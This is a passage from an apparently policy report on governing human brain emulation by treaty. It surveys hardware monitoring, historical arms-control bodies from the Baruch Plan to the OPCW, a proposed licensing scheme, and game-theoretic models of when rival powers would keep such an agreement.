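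The electricity needed to run an emulation will probably fall more slowly than the price, which helps inspectors. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks draw 190 to 230 kilowatts each. One rack holds about 20 terabytes of fast memory, so an emulation with a 2-petabyte state would fill about a hundred racks and draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. The H100s those racks would replace draw only a little more. The difference is small because chip designers have mostly improved arithmetic, and an emulation has little use for more of it.

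Models that need less computing could matter more than cheaper chips. By one well-known estimate, matching the brain's useful work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what a single H100 can do on AI tasks. If engineers could train a compact neural network to copy an emulation's behaviour, it might fit in one server. No one knows whether such a copy would stay faithful for more than a short time. It might also count as a simulation and so fall outside a treaty.

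### The tools and how ready they are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to use. The tools a treaty most needs are generally the least developed. The table gives the paper's ratings for the first four tools. The paper does not rate the last two, and the remarks on emulation are a separate judgement.

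| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness against emulation |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Usable now for large sites | Future emulations may be small |
| Chip register | Needs engineering, no new science | Misses chips already in private hands |
| Metering inside chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread | Counts arithmetic, which emulation uses sparingly |
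| Microscope export records | Partial | Light microscopes and home-made instruments |
| Whistleblower schemes | Usable now | Few people need to know once the file exists |

A chip register would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023. Registering the existing stock is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they guess that about a million will remain unaccounted for. If these are roughly as capable as H100s, they could run about fifty emulations. The hidden stock would shrink over the years as chips aged and broke down, provided that the register caught every new chip.

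Meters inside the chips would work poorly. An emulation occupies 20,000 H100s but performs only about as many operations per second as 600 of them can on AI work, so a meter that counted operations would show a nearly idle cluster. Counting the hours each chip is switched on would work better and requires only simple electricity meters.

Power companies have shown that monitoring the grid can reveal even small sites. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each neighbourhood with the power recorded by customers' meters, searched where the totals differed, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But the utility wanted to catch the thieves, whereas a government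 running its own secret project would control the grid records. It could also build a private power station, a case Parshall sets aside.

Inspectors could get around false records by staying on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre gates as feasible within two years. Under the START I arms treaty, American inspectors similarly kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Russian missile factory. Cameras inside data centres would show whether anyone added or removed chips. Military sites would be harder to monitor because governments guard them from this kind of scrutiny.

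Whistleblowers are most useful while a project employs many people, and running a stolen emulation file might take only a few dozen. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that relevant staff make regular visits of equal length to an office the inspectors control, so that an employer cannot tell who has talked. They doubt this would work against a government that can choose loyal staff and keep each of them from knowing the whole project. Scanning suits this kind of secrecy, because a technician who swells small cubes of tissue need not know whose brain they came from or what the scan is for.

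### Telling an emulation from other computing

Suppose inspectors are inside a data centre whose owner declares 200,000 chips and says they all run AI. On current hardware, an emulation would use the chips differently. AI relies on tensor cores, circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers quickly. A brain model is too sparse and irregular for tensor cores, so it runs on the chip's general-purpose circuits and is limited mainly by memory. The chips running it also exchange signals thousands of times a second.

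From the outside, a brain emulation might look like a climate model or a simulation of molecules, and Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish such work from AI training. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from combined power, network and chip data, but only where users were not trying to deceive it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested their detector on artificial data because they lacked real recordings. Recordings of real chips are beginning to appear, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set that includes training runs hidden inside other work. No human brain emulation exists to record, but inspectors could run a mouse emulation on their own machines to learn what to look for.

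Baker and colleagues also describe a method that does not require recognising the hidden work. Inspectors estimate everything the chips did and subtract what the owner has declared:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is the power the chips draw and *e* is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. The least reliable term is *e* because it changes with the type of work, so several different workloads could use the same amount of electricity. Chip-hours are easier to count, but the count must be very accurate. At the Nebraska site in 2028, an error of 2% would be large enough to hide an emulation.

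Rules written for AI could also accidentally permit emulation. The draft treaty mentioned earlier would allow limits on the numerical precision of chips, to separate AI, which can use low-precision numbers, from scientific computing, which often needs higher precision. A brain model can run at the higher precision with about 50% more memory. A country could therefore obey a ban on advanced AI and still run emulations on the chips left available for science. To prevent this, inspectors would have to examine the code itself, or owners would have to move all other scientific work to different machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an option.

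### Emulations as inspectors

Shulman proposed a way to inspect secret sites without learning their secrets. Suppose two hostile countries each make emulations by copying one saved person whose loyalty they have tested thoroughly. Copies from both countries form a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering and whose code anyone can read, and both sides check that the pictures and sounds reaching the team are genuine. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, so they can't hide codes in them, and each inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. At regular intervals the operators restore the inspectors to their saved states, so they forget what they saw. A government could then admit them almost anywhere, because only their verdict would leave the site.

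The scheme cannot prevent the first emulation, since it needs emulations to work. It also depends on each country trusting its own lineage. Hanson's objection that copies drift apart is weaker here than elsewhere, because each copy works only briefly before its memory is reset. A bigger problem is that if the inspected country supplies the computers, it might read the inspectors' minds or feed them false images, even if the program is completely open. Baker and colleagues face the same difficulty with ordinary monitoring, and suggest small computer clusters that both sides guard together. Jointly guarding 20,000 chips, at $40,000 an hour for one inspector, would be far more awkward. Hidden emulations would also be cheap by the time emulated inspectors were.

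Erasing inspectors' memories also has drawbacks. An inspector who remembers nothing cannot notice that a wall has moved since the last visit. If the accused government denies a reported violation, the inspectors will no longer know what they saw, unless someone has kept sealed copies of them from before the erasure. The treaty would also require routinely erasing the experiences of its own staff, a practice it might well forbid to everyone else.

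### Uranium and germs

Uranium is a physical material that nobody can copy, so nuclear inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare the totals with a country's declarations. It also leaves traces. In 2003 Iran refurbished a workshop in Tehran before inspectors could take samples there, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors could count computer chips much as they count uranium, but scanning a brain leaves no such particles, and a laboratory that had finished a scan could go back to mapping mouse brains.

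Uranium enrichment can be hard to detect from its power use. A hall of centrifuges that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year may draw only about 100 kilowatts, some 300 times less than an emulation would need on today's chips. Inspectors look for the uranium going in, the specialised parts and the people who know how to use them. The early stages of emulation offer similar clues in microscopes, storage and staff, although these have many more innocent uses than centrifuges do.

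A biological weapon can start from a vial of bacteria, which grow in the same tanks that make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades after signing it. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not settle the matter until the 1990s. Anyone who has a brain file can also make more, but the file does nothing without a large computer, whereas bacteria need only warmth and food. If a rack of ordinary servers becomes enough to run an emulation, that difference will disappear, and inspectors will have nothing as distinctive as anthrax to test for.

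## What kind of world body has been proposed

Inspections require an organisation with the authority to send inspectors and a rule for responding to violations. Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for a world body on emulation. Existing designs are for nuclear energy, chemical weapons and AI, and they differ mainly in how much power they give an international staff. The weakest bodies only advise governments, while stronger ones set standards, issue licences or inspect. The most ambitious plan would have let the world body own the dangerous technology and punish anyone who built it privately.

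### The Baruch Plan

The oldest proposal was for controlling atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it on behalf of the United States to a United Nations commission of 12 countries on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), as his speech became known, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every activity dangerous to world security, including the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because its inspectors would not recognise cheating if they knew less than the people they were policing. Baruch left its budget and internal voting rules to a later charter.

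Ownership would make inspection easier. If only the Authority may run such plants, inspectors can treat any other plant as a violation without having to work out what it is for. Baruch took this idea from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department that spring. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the consultants thought inspection alone could never be enough. In their version, the Authority would also mine and refine all uranium, work that Baruch shifted to private industry. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's reactors across many countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

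Baruch added penalties, fixed in advance by treaty, for holding a bomb or the material for one, seizing an Authority plant, obstructing the Authority's staff, or running a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. He wanted the penalties to be swift because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. The commission's own report, in extracts held by the National Library of New Zealand, went further and would have barred any government from using a veto to obstruct inspections.

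The two sides disagreed most about who would disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. Moscow would have revealed secrets while Washington had given up little and could still walk away. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, national law would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. On 31 December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

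The Soviet Union said it had abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had already denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Papers from Stalin's files suggest that Moscow was a little more flexible about inspection than it appeared. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. But Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that nothing would have made him abandon it.

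American sincerity was also doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause may also have been pointless, since the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement was war, whatever the voting rules.

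Governments negotiating over emulation today would have one advantage over those that negotiated over atomic weapons in 1946. No country has a human emulation, so none would have to give one up first. That advantage would disappear with the first good scan, because other countries could not count copies of a file the way they could have counted American bombs being handed over. An international authority could perhaps have bought the world's uranium mines, but it could hardly buy every large data centre.

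### What existing agencies can do

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much looser arrangement than the Baruch Plan, and in 1957 it became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) contrasts the Baruch Plan, which would have concentrated nuclear materials and expertise in one body, with Eisenhower's proposal, under which governments would spread them widely in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb. The IAEA gives technical help and publishes safety standards, and it carries out inspections only where a state has agreed to them. It does not license national reactors and cannot close them.

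About 180 countries belong to the agency, and each has one vote at its annual conference. A 35-member board makes most decisions by simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. No country has a veto. Members pay dues according to their wealth, and the regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. When inspectors find a violation, the board tells the state to correct it and reports it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state refuses, the agency can withdraw its help, ask for its equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose harsher measures, and any of its permanent members can veto them.

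This procedure can be very slow. An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the board did not formally find Iran in violation until September 2005. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed, whereas Baruch had worried about a gap of 12 months.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is somewhat stronger. It carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which all but four countries have joined. A council of 41 members decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, and members pay dues on the United Nations scale. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member is known to have demanded such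 an inspection in almost thirty years, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would look foolish and invite a demand in return.

The convention's definition of a chemical weapon would also be useful for regulating emulation. It covers any toxic chemical, including ones not yet invented, unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that suits that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, but no one may load it into a shell. The treaty also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous substances, such as sarin, for research, medicine and testing protective equipment.

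If a member breaks the rules, the OPCW can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures to the other members, or refer the case to the United Nations. In April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators blamed its air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. Russia and China had vetoed Security Council sanctions in 2017, and nobody has found a way to make such a body punish a state that a permanent member wants to protect.

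### Proposals since 2013

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, favours a single treaty for several dangerous technologies because people can develop them anywhere and they raise similar problems. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) considers which organisation might write it. The UN General Assembly is the usual source of global treaties, but only a member state or certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The World Health Organization had by then produced only one treaty, on tobacco. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, prefers non-binding documents. Wilson and Baum lean towards a new body that would first study the technologies and later draft the treaty. They do not propose voting rules, a budget or penalties.

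The proposal's examples are bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering. Emulation is not among them, but it supports the argument because it combines tissue preservation, microscopy, neuroscience and computing, so separate treaties on AI and biotechnology could each leave part of it out. But inspectors who specialise in viruses would be of little use in a data centre, and every government would find something to object to in a treaty that covered all these technologies.

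Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with a narrower task. Industry would write most of the standards for AI, because companies can revise them faster than legislatures can pass laws. The agency would help states enforce a few "red lines", such as bans on building AI weapons or systems that no one could contain, but states would still do most of the enforcing. If the agency closely followed its model, the IAEA, a board would decide by majority and the Security Council would deal with serious violations. The proposal is about AI, and a human emulation running in a secure building would not obviously cross either of those red lines.

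Chesterman also explains why AI researchers cannot police themselves. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to put off the riskiest gene-splicing experiments. They succeeded partly because nearly all of them worked for public institutions and most of the leading researchers could attend one meeting. AI has become too large and competitive for that, but emulation is still a small field, and many of its researchers depend on public grants. They could probably agree on limits to human scanning within a year, long before any treaty. Funders could then make those limits a condition of grants, though a defence ministry or a rich individual could still ignore the limits.

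*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) provides a draft treaty. States would ban any AI system whose development took more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. The upper limit was already out of date, since outside estimates for GPT-4, released that March, are about twenty times higher. Any state could join. Members would report their own large stocks of chips, tell the Security Council about suspected violations and meet every year in Geneva. The draft contains no penalties and leaves the agency that would check compliance, including its voting rules and budget, to later talks.

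Miotti never mentions emulation, but the wording would probably ban it. The draft's definition of AI includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", and a separate clause prohibits human-level AI whatever its computing needs. A faithful human emulation would meet both descriptions. The numerical cap would matter less, because it counts only the operations needed to develop a system. If running the system also counted, an emulation performing about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second would reach the limit in

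10²⁴ / (6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.7 million seconds

or about 19 days.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft, which contains the 16-chip registration rule, would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller ones and restrict some research. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligent AI, members could respond without waiting for the Security Council, first with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force. The training cap would barely restrict an emulation, because most of its parameter values come from a scan. The registration rule would cover the computers it runs on, so inspectors might find an emulation but have no clear grounds for stopping it.

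| Body | What it may do | Who decides | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's Authority | Own, license, inspect, research | Left to a charter | Fixed penalties, no veto |
| IAEA | Advise, set standards, inspect by agreement | Board of 35, mostly by simple majority | Loss of help and rights, report to the Security Council |
| OPCW | Inspect, including at short notice | Council of 41, by two-thirds | Loss of rights, joint measures, referral to the UN |
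| Chesterman's agency | Enforce a few red lines with states | Presumably a board like the IAEA's | Mostly left to states |
| Miotti's treaty | Cap AI development, agency to follow | Yearly conference of members | Report to the Security Council |
| 2025 draft | Cap training, register and monitor chips | US- and China-led coalition | Members act directly |

### One regulator, several or none

All these proposals assume that one organisation should be in charge. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argued in 2024 that AI would more likely end up under a "regime complex", a patchwork of institutions with overlapping tasks and different members, like the one that already handles climate policy. One institution could assess the science of AI while others set technical standards or dealt with military uses. Governments can start such bodies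 quickly, and if one is deadlocked the others carry on.

Much of a patchwork system for regulating emulation already exists. Hospitals and ethics boards control human tissue, export-control offices monitor chips and some microscopes, and data-protection authorities supervise personal records. Their duties stop around the point where someone starts running the emulation, and no agency is clearly responsible for a running copy of a dead person. Overlapping bodies also let a government choose the most lenient one. That is tolerable for technical standards but dangerous for emulation files, because a single leak is enough to lose control of them.

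Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, opposed any global AI regulator in a 2023 paper. He doubted that rival powers would obey one, noted that governments had cheated on earlier arms treaties, and thought the surveillance needed for worldwide enforcement could itself be dangerous. He considered professional codes, industry standards and constant contact between experts more realistic. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is an example of such cheating, though the treaty it violated had no inspectors. Treaties with inspectors have a better record. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile its members declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in total.

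Thierer's alternatives would work best now, while emulation is a small and mostly open science. Once copies of people became profitable, researchers would have a financial reason to break professional codes. For the next decade or so, a patchwork of rules plus an agreement among researchers is probably enough. The argument for a single body gets much stronger as a full human scan approaches, because one careless jurisdiction could then undo everyone else's restraint.

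### What governments had built by late 2026

The United Nations has two AI institutions, neither of which can give orders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss AI. Both debuted in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Of the countries taking part, 111 had never before joined a discussion of AI.

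In Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states for a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes the framework as including shared safety measures, common testing methods, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Those are powers to advise, set standards and perhaps inspect, and the list does not include licences or punishments. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

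The Paris Call for AI Security is a voluntary declaration promoted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and suggested making its principles a condition of market access. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. In September President Trump had obtained a separate agreement from AI executives that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) in The Brussels Times.

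None of these AI initiatives addresses brain emulation. They could still cover it unintentionally, depending on how they eventually define an AI system, but the panel, the Dialogue and the Paris Call have no rules yet that would apply to it.

Documents on neurotechnology come closer to covering brain emulation. In November 2025 UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under a draft of the text, each state would take whatever legal steps it thought suitable under its own constitution, and UNESCO would not inspect anyone. The recommendation is mainly about devices that read or alter the nervous system, such as implants and headsets, so it could affect the recording of living brains, but it was not written for copies running on a computer. A 2019 recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines neurotechnology to include devices and procedures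 that "emulate" the structure and function of neural systems. On a plain reading that covers whole brain emulation, though the recommendation is not binding and contains little more than a call for responsible innovation.

Guterres also sent the General Assembly a report on neurotechnology in August 2026. It recommends that states forbid courts and police from forcing brain-reading on people and give neural data the highest legal protection, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). These recommendations do not bind governments either. Strict rules on storing and sharing neural data might cover the scan of an identifiable person. In many countries, however, data-protection law does not cover the dead, and every known scanning method starts with a dead brain.

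In September the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on "neuro-AI". The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* defines the term as systems that combine AI with neurotechnology to monitor, interpret or interact with neural activity and cognitive processes. The group considers the whole chain of hardware, data, models and companies behind individual devices. Its five recommendations include stronger protection for brain data, responsible development of large AI models trained on that data, and a review of the relevant EU laws, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

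This definition fits digital twins built from scans of living patients. *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain*, an article in the EU's Horizon Magazine, uses "digital twin" for a personalised brain model on which surgeons could rehearse an operation. The definition fits an emulation built from preserved tissue less well, because the tissue has no neural activity to monitor, though a lawyer could argue that the scan is brain data and the emulation a product of it. The group looks at the whole chain, which would still be a sensible starting point for an emulation law because the scan, the file and the computers may be in different countries.

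### A licence for emulation

If governments asked a body modelled on the OPCW to license human emulation, they would first have to decide what needs a licence. The technical definition of a "whole brain" model, one with at least 90% of the neurons, would be a poor legal test because a laboratory could avoid it by stopping at 89% or by leaving out the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. A few people born without a cerebellum lead fairly independent lives, so a model with only a fifth of the usual neurons might still be a person.

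The amount of human tissue scanned would be a safer test. A limit of one cubic centimetre per brain would be about a thousand times the largest piece mapped so far, yet less than a thousandth of a human brain. The cheapest proposed method would need 16,000 microscope-years to scan 1,200 cubic centimetres, so one microscope would take about 13 years to reach the limit. Inspectors could check the amount of tissue that laboratories declare against their microscope hours. The limit must apply to each brain, not each laboratory, or a government could divide one brain among 1,200 institutes and never need a licence.

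| Activity | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and modelling animals | No licence | National regulator |
| Preserving a whole human brain well enough to scan | Registration | National regulator |
| Scanning more than 1 cm³ of one human brain | Licence | National regulator, then the council |
| Keeping or copying the resulting file | Licence for each site | Council |
| Running a model built from it | Licence for each machine and number of copies | Council |

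This scheme would not restrict Stanford's digital twin, because brain imaging cannot trace connections. It would not restrict mouse research either, even though most of the knowledge needed to emulate a human brain will come from mice. Someone could get around the scanning rule by training a compact neural network to imitate an emulation, so the licence to run a model would also have to cover anything trained on its output.

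A national regulator would vet each application, the body's technical staff would check it, and a council of 41 would vote. If a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*, the smallest group that can block it is

*b* = *n* − *k* + 1

Under the OPCW's two-thirds rule, a licence needs 28 votes, so 14 members can block it. Stopping a short-notice inspection takes three-quarters, or 31 votes, so any 11 members can ensure it goes ahead. Both rules favour caution, because a divided council refuses the licence and lets the inspection proceed.

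The body could apply the same arithmetic to the brain file by encrypting it and splitting the key among seven countries, so that any five could unlock it together and any three could block access. This protects a stored file well. A running emulation is harder to protect because its computer normally has to hold the decrypted data in memory, where the host country might copy it, so the participating countries would have to guard the computer jointly.

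The world body could also own the only legal emulations, following the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. Inspectors would not have to determine what an emulation was for, because any copy outside the body's own sites would be illegal. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation all year on today's chips would cost about $350 million, most of the IAEA's total annual spending. Falling chip prices would make this affordable, but the body's monopoly on emulated workers would then make control of it very valuable. Licensing with inspection is more modest and probably better, at least until someone has shown that a human emulation works.

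The scanning licence matters most. A scan takes a year or more, which gives the council time to investigate, debate and vote, but the finished file can leave the country in weeks. In Iran's case, more than four years passed between discovery and sanctions, and a council that moved ten times faster would still be too late to stop the file from leaving. The body should therefore send its first inspectors to microscope halls and tissue banks, and develop expertise in data centres later.

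Punishing violators would face the same obstacle as in 1946. The council could vote to revoke licences and suspend members, but the United States or China could still veto binding sanctions in the Security Council. The two countries also pay about 22% and 20% of UN dues, respectively. If the new body used the same scale, either could cripple it by withholding payment.

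## When the major powers would agree

The United States and China could each cripple a licensing body for emulation, so such a body can work only if both governments prefer its rules to a race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when that might happen. Nobody knows what a human emulation would be worth to Washington or Beijing, so any numbers in a game-theory model are only illustrative. The model can still show which quantities matter and whether increasing each one makes agreement more or less likely.

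### Keeping a promise year after year

Suppose two rival states agree not to emulate human brains, and every year each of them either complies or secretly cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff *R*. If both cheat, they are in a race and each gets *P*. If only one cheats, it gets *T*, for temptation, and the state it deceives gets *S*. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If the states chose only once, each would do better by cheating no matter what the other did, so both would cheat and get *P*, although both prefer *R*.

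Over many years, a cheat has to live with the other side's reaction. Suppose each state complies until it catches the other cheating, and then races for good. Let δ (delta) be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Complying for ever is worth

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

A cheat collects *T* for one year and *P* in every later year, which is worth

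*T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

A government has no reason to cheat if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, so a government that cares half as much about next year as about this one will keep its promise. If the payoff from cheating rises to *T* = 20, the weight must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. The weight also includes the chance that the agreement will still exist next year. A perfectly patient government that sees a 15% chance each year of the agreement collapsing for unrelated reasons has a weight of 0.85, so it would comply when *T* = 5 but cheat when *T* = 20.

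Slow detection makes this worse. If a cheat enjoys *L* years before the other side reacts, the condition becomes

δᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The table shows how much patience a four-year delay, like the one before the UN punished Iran, would require.

| Payoffs | Weight needed if the reaction takes one year | If it takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| *T* = 20, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
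| *T* = 20, *R* = 3, *P* = −5 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

In the last row, both sides expect a race to hurt them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that it could, because developers who are racing spend less on safety research, refuse to delay to install and test controls, and avoid controls that slow their systems down. They are writing about AI, but a rushed emulation project would have similar reasons to skip its tests on mice. The more both governments fear such a race, the lower *P* falls and the easier it is for them to keep an agreement.

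All of this assumes that the deceived state can still react. A winner-takes-all technology might remove that possibility. Let *q* be the chance that a single successful act of cheating makes the cheat too strong to challenge, so that it collects *T* every year from then on. A very patient government looks almost entirely at the long run, and it will comply only if

*R* ≥ *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*, or *q* ≤ (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*)

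With *T* = 5, a government complies as long as *q*, the chance of a permanent win, is no more than 50%. With *T* = 20, the limit is about 11%. More patience no longer helps, because a patient government also values permanent dominance more highly. The growth rate therefore matters a great deal for diplomacy. If economies doubled every month, *q* could be high, but at the rates that RAND simulated, it would be close to zero.

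### If both sides would rather abstain

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. A government might dislike the idea of copying people, or fear what the copies would do, and want emulation only as protection against a rival that had it. Then *R* is larger than *T*, and each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Each state may still cheat if it doubts that the other will show restraint.

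If a government puts the chance that its rival will comply at *p*, it should comply too when

*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *T* + *P* − *S*)

With *R* = 5, *T* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, a one-in-three chance that the other state will comply is enough to make complying worthwhile. If being deceived would be a disaster, with *S* = −20, the government must be 91% sure that the other will comply. A decisive technology can therefore start a race even between two states that would both prefer to do without it. Inspection helps here mainly by reassuring honest governments, and it does not have to be good enough to deter dishonest ones.

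Emulation is probably closer to this second game than advanced AI is. If AI already supplies cheap labour, a country that gives up human emulation loses little output, and *T* is small. But a ruler with personal reasons for wanting emulation may have a very large *T*, which foreign intelligence services cannot see. Competition could also turn one game into the other. Bostrom and colleagues share Shulman's worry that countries which protect digital workers could lose out, so even a government that wanted these protections might drop them.

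### Inspection and military secrets

A state that intends to comply may still refuse the inspections that would prove it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to cut their weapons by the same proportion, yet governments have rarely done this. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating often also see where a country's forces are, how good they are and how an enemy could destroy them.

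Suppose *m* measures how much inspectors can see. They need at least some level *m*₁ to catch a violation in time, and the inspected state can safely show them no more than *m*₂. An agreement is possible only if

*m*₁ ≤ *m* ≤ *m*₂

If *m*₁ is larger than *m*₂, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though both know it is wasteful. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

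Iraq had reason for its fears. UN inspectors spent much of the 1990s looking for banned weapons there, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' operation to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British aircraft had bombed the country weeks before the reports.

Governments have sometimes solved the problem by banning only what they can check from a distance. Other countries can detect explosions in the air, under water and in space, so the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests there in August 1963. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty left out underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for more than 25 years.

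Vaynman returned to the subject with Tristan Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is also woven deeply into a country's economy and armed forces. Both are true of an emulation running in a large data centre. An inspector who can tell whether 200,000 chips include a human emulation may also learn about the owner's military AI, code-breaking and commercial secrets. (Shulman's emulated inspectors, who forget what they saw, are an attempt to get around exactly this.)

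Inspecting brain-scanning facilities is much less sensitive than inspecting data centres. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about a country's missiles or codes from a hall of biological microscopes, so they could look closely enough to detect a human brain scan without threatening anyone's defences. Scanning is therefore the most promising subject for a first agreement between rivals. This opportunity lasts only until somebody finishes a scan, because inspectors would then have to enter data centres.

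### How many countries must join

Even when the major powers are willing to join a treaty, other countries may prefer to benefit from it without joining. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed this problem for environmental treaties in the paper "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) and the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force states to keep a treaty, so Barrett looked for self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

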